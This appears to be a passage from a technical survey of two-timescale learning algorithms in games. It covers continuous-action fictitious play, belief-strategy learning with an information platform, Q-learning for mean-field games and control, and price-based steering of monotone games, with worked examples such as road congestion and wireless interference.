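Q_i ← Q_i + μ_k [r_i(·, a_{-i}) − Q_i].
3. It draws a second action b from the softmax density, which is proportional to exp(Q_i(b)/τ), and moves its strategy towards always playing b:
π_i ← π_i + λ_k [e(b) − π_i].

The strategy is then a weighted list of past draws, which is easy to store and sample from. The function Q_i is harder to store, and Perkins and colleagues only suggest methods, such as combining a finite set of basis functions.

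A driver who sees the traffic on every road can carry out step 2 by working out how long each route would have taken, but payoff-based learners cannot.

Borkar's theorem does not cover this algorithm because its iterates are functions and measures, which belong to infinite-dimensional spaces. The earlier proof uses one window length that works from every starting point in a bounded region. In infinite dimensions, boundedness does not guarantee that such a length exists, because a bounded sequence of functions can oscillate faster and faster and have no convergent subsequence. Perkins and colleagues therefore require the iterates to stay in compact sets, where every sequence has a convergent subsequence.

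This is possible because the distance between strategies is measured in the bounded Lipschitz norm, under which always playing 0.500 is close to always playing 0.501. Under total variation, which compares the probabilities of all sets of actions, those two strategies are as far apart as any two can be. The value functions stay in a compact set because they are averages of reward functions whose slopes have a common bound.

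With these changes, the two-timescale argument shows that the strategies follow the smoothed best-response dynamics. The Lyapunov function for potential games again includes the players' entropies, which are defined only for strategies with a density. A strategy stored as a list of past draws has no density. But along the limiting equation, the weight on the initial strategy shrinks like e^{−t}, and the rest of the strategy has a density. The long-run behaviour therefore lies among strategies for which the Lyapunov function is defined.

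If the rewards are bounded and Lipschitz and the connected sets of Nash distributions are isolated from each other, the strategies converge to one of these sets with probability one. Perkins and colleagues overstate this convergence by calling it strong. The probability of every interval converges, but the total-variation distance to the limiting distribution does not shrink to zero, because almost all of the learned strategy's weight is on a countable list of actions that have probability zero under the limiting distribution.

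The bound τ log n on the smoothing bias is useless when n is infinite, but a similar argument gives a finite one. Suppose the interval has length 1 and a player's expected reward changes by at most L per unit of action. Compare softmax with uniform play on a subinterval of length h around the best action. The subinterval loses at most Lh/2 in reward and has entropy log h, while no density on the whole interval has entropy above 0. With h = 2τ/L, the possible gain from deviating is at most

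τ [1 + log(L/(2τ))],

provided that 2τ ≤ L. For L = 3 and τ = 0.1 this is about 0.37. If the reward has a smooth peak well inside the interval, the loss is only about τ/2, or 0.05.

### Unknown parameters: fast strategies, slow beliefs

Sometimes players know the form of their payoffs but not a parameter in it, such as how steeply a price falls as output rises. In *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022) study players who rely on a shared information platform, such as a navigation app. For each parameter s in a finite set, the platform keeps a belief θ(s), the probability that s is the true parameter. It observes strategies and payoffs, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and broadcasts the result. The players then adjust their strategies, for example by best responses or gradient steps.

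In the main theorem, the belief and strategy updates run at comparable rates. Beliefs and strategies converge with probability one if the strategy rule would reach an equilibrium under any fixed belief, varies continuously in a suitable sense, and has isolated equilibria. In the limit, the strategies are an equilibrium for the belief, and every parameter that still has positive probability gives the true payoff distribution at those strategies, though it may give the wrong one at others.

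Wu and colleagues then let the number of stages between belief updates tend to infinity, so that strategies change quickly relative to beliefs. The beliefs can change slowly because the true parameter is constant, unlike the expected rewards in the payoff-based algorithm. The game is fixed between belief updates, so the players can settle into its equilibrium before the next one.

The beliefs are on the slow timescale because they are updated infrequently, but a single update can be large because it uses all the payoffs since the previous one. Borkar's theorem requires small steps, so it doesn't apply. The proof instead uses the fact that the ratio θ(s)/θ(s*), where s* is the true parameter, is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its current value.

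Wu and colleagues state that the strategy rule no longer has to be continuous when beliefs update slowly. This also requires the players to settle between belief updates, even as the belief approaches its limit. Suppose the belief assigns probability θ(s) to a wrong parameter s, and players move a fraction θ(s) of the way to equilibrium at each stage, or jump straight there if θ(s) is exactly zero. They converge under every fixed belief. But if the payoffs make θ(s) shrink exponentially without reaching zero, and each gap between updates is one stage longer than the last, these fractions have a finite sum and the players can stop short of equilibrium.

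Learning can end with a wrong belief, as in this example with two competing firms. Each firm chooses an output between 0 and 3 and has no costs. The true average price is 2 minus total output, but the platform also considers 4 minus three times total output. At the true equilibrium, each firm produces 2/3. If the platform gives both possibilities probability 1/2, each firm produces 1/2. Total output is then 1, and both formulas give an average price of 1, so more data at this output cannot change the belief. Each firm earns 0.5, which is more than the 0.44 it would earn at the true equilibrium, but it could earn 0.0625 more if it alone raised its output to 0.75.

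Wu and colleagues point out that small random changes in output would reveal the true formula, and that their sufficient condition for stability fails at this point. The point may still be stable. Suppose the price noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5 and the firms always play the equilibrium for the current belief, and let ℓ be the log odds of the true formula. Near ℓ = 0, the two predicted prices differ by about ℓ/6, so one observation multiplies ℓ by about 1 + z/3, where z is a standard normal variable. The logarithm of this factor's absolute value is negative on average, so a belief that starts close enough to 1/2 is likely to converge to 1/2.

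The outcome is different when the firms update their beliefs slowly. After n stages at the same output, the factor is about 1 + z√n/3, and its logarithm is positive on average when n is above about 20. Long gaps between updates therefore move the belief away from 1/2, and the firms learn the true price formula unless they start exactly at the wrong point.

### Large populations: the order of speeds selects the solution

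Aggregate fictitious play is an option for mid-sized populations, but its table has 1.5 million entries per player when there are three actions and 1,000 players. A mean-field game replaces the other players with a distribution m, the share of the population in each state, which one player is too small to affect. At equilibrium, a policy is optimal for a single player given m, and a population that follows this policy produces m.

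The goal may instead be to find the policy that minimises the population's average cost, a problem called mean-field control. Suppose that road A always has a cost of 0.6 and the cost of road B equals the share m of drivers who use it. At equilibrium, 60 per cent of drivers use B and every driver's cost is 0.6. The average cost is 0.6(1 − m) + m², which reaches its minimum of 0.51 when only 30 per cent use B.

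*Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) uses one algorithm for both mean field games and mean field control, and the relative speeds of its two updates determine which problem it solves. A representative player updates action values as in ordinary Q-learning and moves its estimate of the population distribution m towards the state it has just reached. If the values update faster than m, the player learns its best policy against an almost fixed population, which leads to the equilibrium of the game. If m updates faster, the population adapts to each policy before the values change much, so the values include the effect of everyone changing together, as the control problem requires. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) gives the same two orderings for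 problems that end after a fixed number of steps. According to Angiuli and colleagues, earlier two-timescale methods by Mguni and colleagues (2018) and by Subramanian and Mahajan (2019) address only the game.

Swapping the step sizes is not quite enough for the control problem. To value action a in state x, the learner needs the population distribution that would result if everyone took a in x and followed the current policy in every other state. Angiuli and colleagues therefore keep a separate distribution and simulated path for every state-action pair. The transitions must also depend on the learner's estimate of m, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not in a real population.

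Angiuli and colleagues prove convergence for the game by applying Borkar's theorem, first to an idealised version without noise and then to versions that learn from samples. The proof requires that every action lead from any state to any other with at least some minimum probability, and that the transitions not depend too strongly on m. The reduced equation for m must also have a single rest point that attracts all solutions. Angiuli and colleagues assume this because their sufficient condition for it holds only when the temperature is high enough.

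They bound the distance between the learned distribution and an exact one by a constant times e^{−δ/τ}, where δ is the gap in value between the best actions and the next best. This is much smaller than the usual bias of order τ, but it depends on δ not shrinking to zero as τ falls. In the road example δ does shrink to zero, because both roads have a cost of 0.6 at equilibrium. Softmax produces a 60–40 split when B's cost is lower by about 0.4τ, so δ/τ stays near 0.4 and the bound does not shrink as τ falls.

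The learned distribution does approach 60 per cent in this example. The construction fails at its last step, which replaces softmax with an exact best response and so sends everyone to B. The theorem therefore does not cover many congestion problems, where several routes are equally good at equilibrium and drivers use them in unequal shares. For mean-field control, Angiuli and colleagues assume that a single deterministic policy is best, whereas the 70–30 split requires drivers to randomise.

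*Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) extends both problems to continuous spaces. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025) gives a finite-time analysis of games in which a leader sets the terms and a large population responds.

Nested loops are the main alternative to two step sizes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls them the standard method for very large populations. Each round fixes the population distribution, trains one policy with an ordinary single-agent algorithm, and simulates the population that follows this policy to get the next distribution. The policy again adapts faster than the population, but the population can change completely in one round. In the road example, if everyone starts on A, the best response moves everyone to B, and the next best response moves everyone back to A. Averaging the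 distribution over rounds, which amounts to fictitious play on m, makes the population change more slowly and brings its share on B to 60 per cent.

### Steering players whose rewards are unknown

The survey *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) lists smart grids, traffic control, wireless communication and cybersecurity as uses for multi-agent decision-making over networks. In such systems the equilibrium may be bad for the network as a whole, so a manager may want to move it. *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2024) gives a way to do this with prices, without the manager knowing the players' rewards or possible actions.

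One of their applications is a wireless access point that limits interference, the sum of the devices' transmission powers weighted by how strongly each signal reaches the receiver. To see how the method works, take two devices with powers x_1 and x_2, each earning x_i(2 − x_1 − x_2) before charges, and let the interference be x_1 + x_2/2. At every turn:

1. Each device moves its power along a noisy estimate of the slope of its reward, minus its charge per unit of power, with step μ_k. The charge is p for device 1 and p/2 for device 2.
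2. The access point measures the interference and updates the price with the smaller step λ_k:
p ← p + λ_k (interference − target).

For a fixed price near zero, the devices settle at x_1 = (2 − 1.5p)/3 and x_2 = 2/3, so the interference is 1 − p/2. With a target of 0.8, the slow equation is p' = 0.2 − p/2, so the price converges to 0.4. Device 1, whose signal interferes more, cuts its power from 0.67 to 0.47. The access point never observes either device's reward or individual power.

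Chandak and colleagues prove that the players' actions meet the target in the limit with probability one. The proof requires a strongly monotone game, which gives the players a single equilibrium at every price, and some combination of actions strictly within the players' limits that meets the target. The method also handles several linear targets at once. To minimise a quadratic cost, the manager can set the targets so that the error it observes is the slope of that cost.

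The proven convergence rate is slow. If λ_k²/μ_k³ → 0, the mean squared error in meeting the target is at most of order μ_k + 1/(kλ_k), which is close to k^(−1/4) with the best step sizes. Halving the typical error can therefore take about 256 times as many plays. Most faster rates require the slow update to be a contraction, but the limits on the players' actions can prevent this. In the wireless example, neither device transmits at prices of 5 and 6, so the access point lowers both prices at the same speed and the gap between them does not shrink. Near the price of 0.4 the devices do respond, so convergence there should be faster than the general bound.

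Chandak, Haque and Bambos apply their k^(−2/3) bound for contractions to a related algorithm in strongly monotone games with linear constraints. Chandak and colleagues note that their own slow update becomes a contraction if the actions have no limits and the constraints meet further conditions.

The evidence for this method consists of proofs and simulations, not tests on a deployed network. Players need unbiased estimates of their payoff slopes, and Chandak and colleagues say this requirement rules out estimates made from a player's own rewards alone. They also assume that players follow those slopes without trying to manipulate the price, which is reasonable for devices that run a programmed protocol. They argue that a small group of selfish users has too little effect on the total to gain from manipulation, but for large groups they offer only a conjecture.
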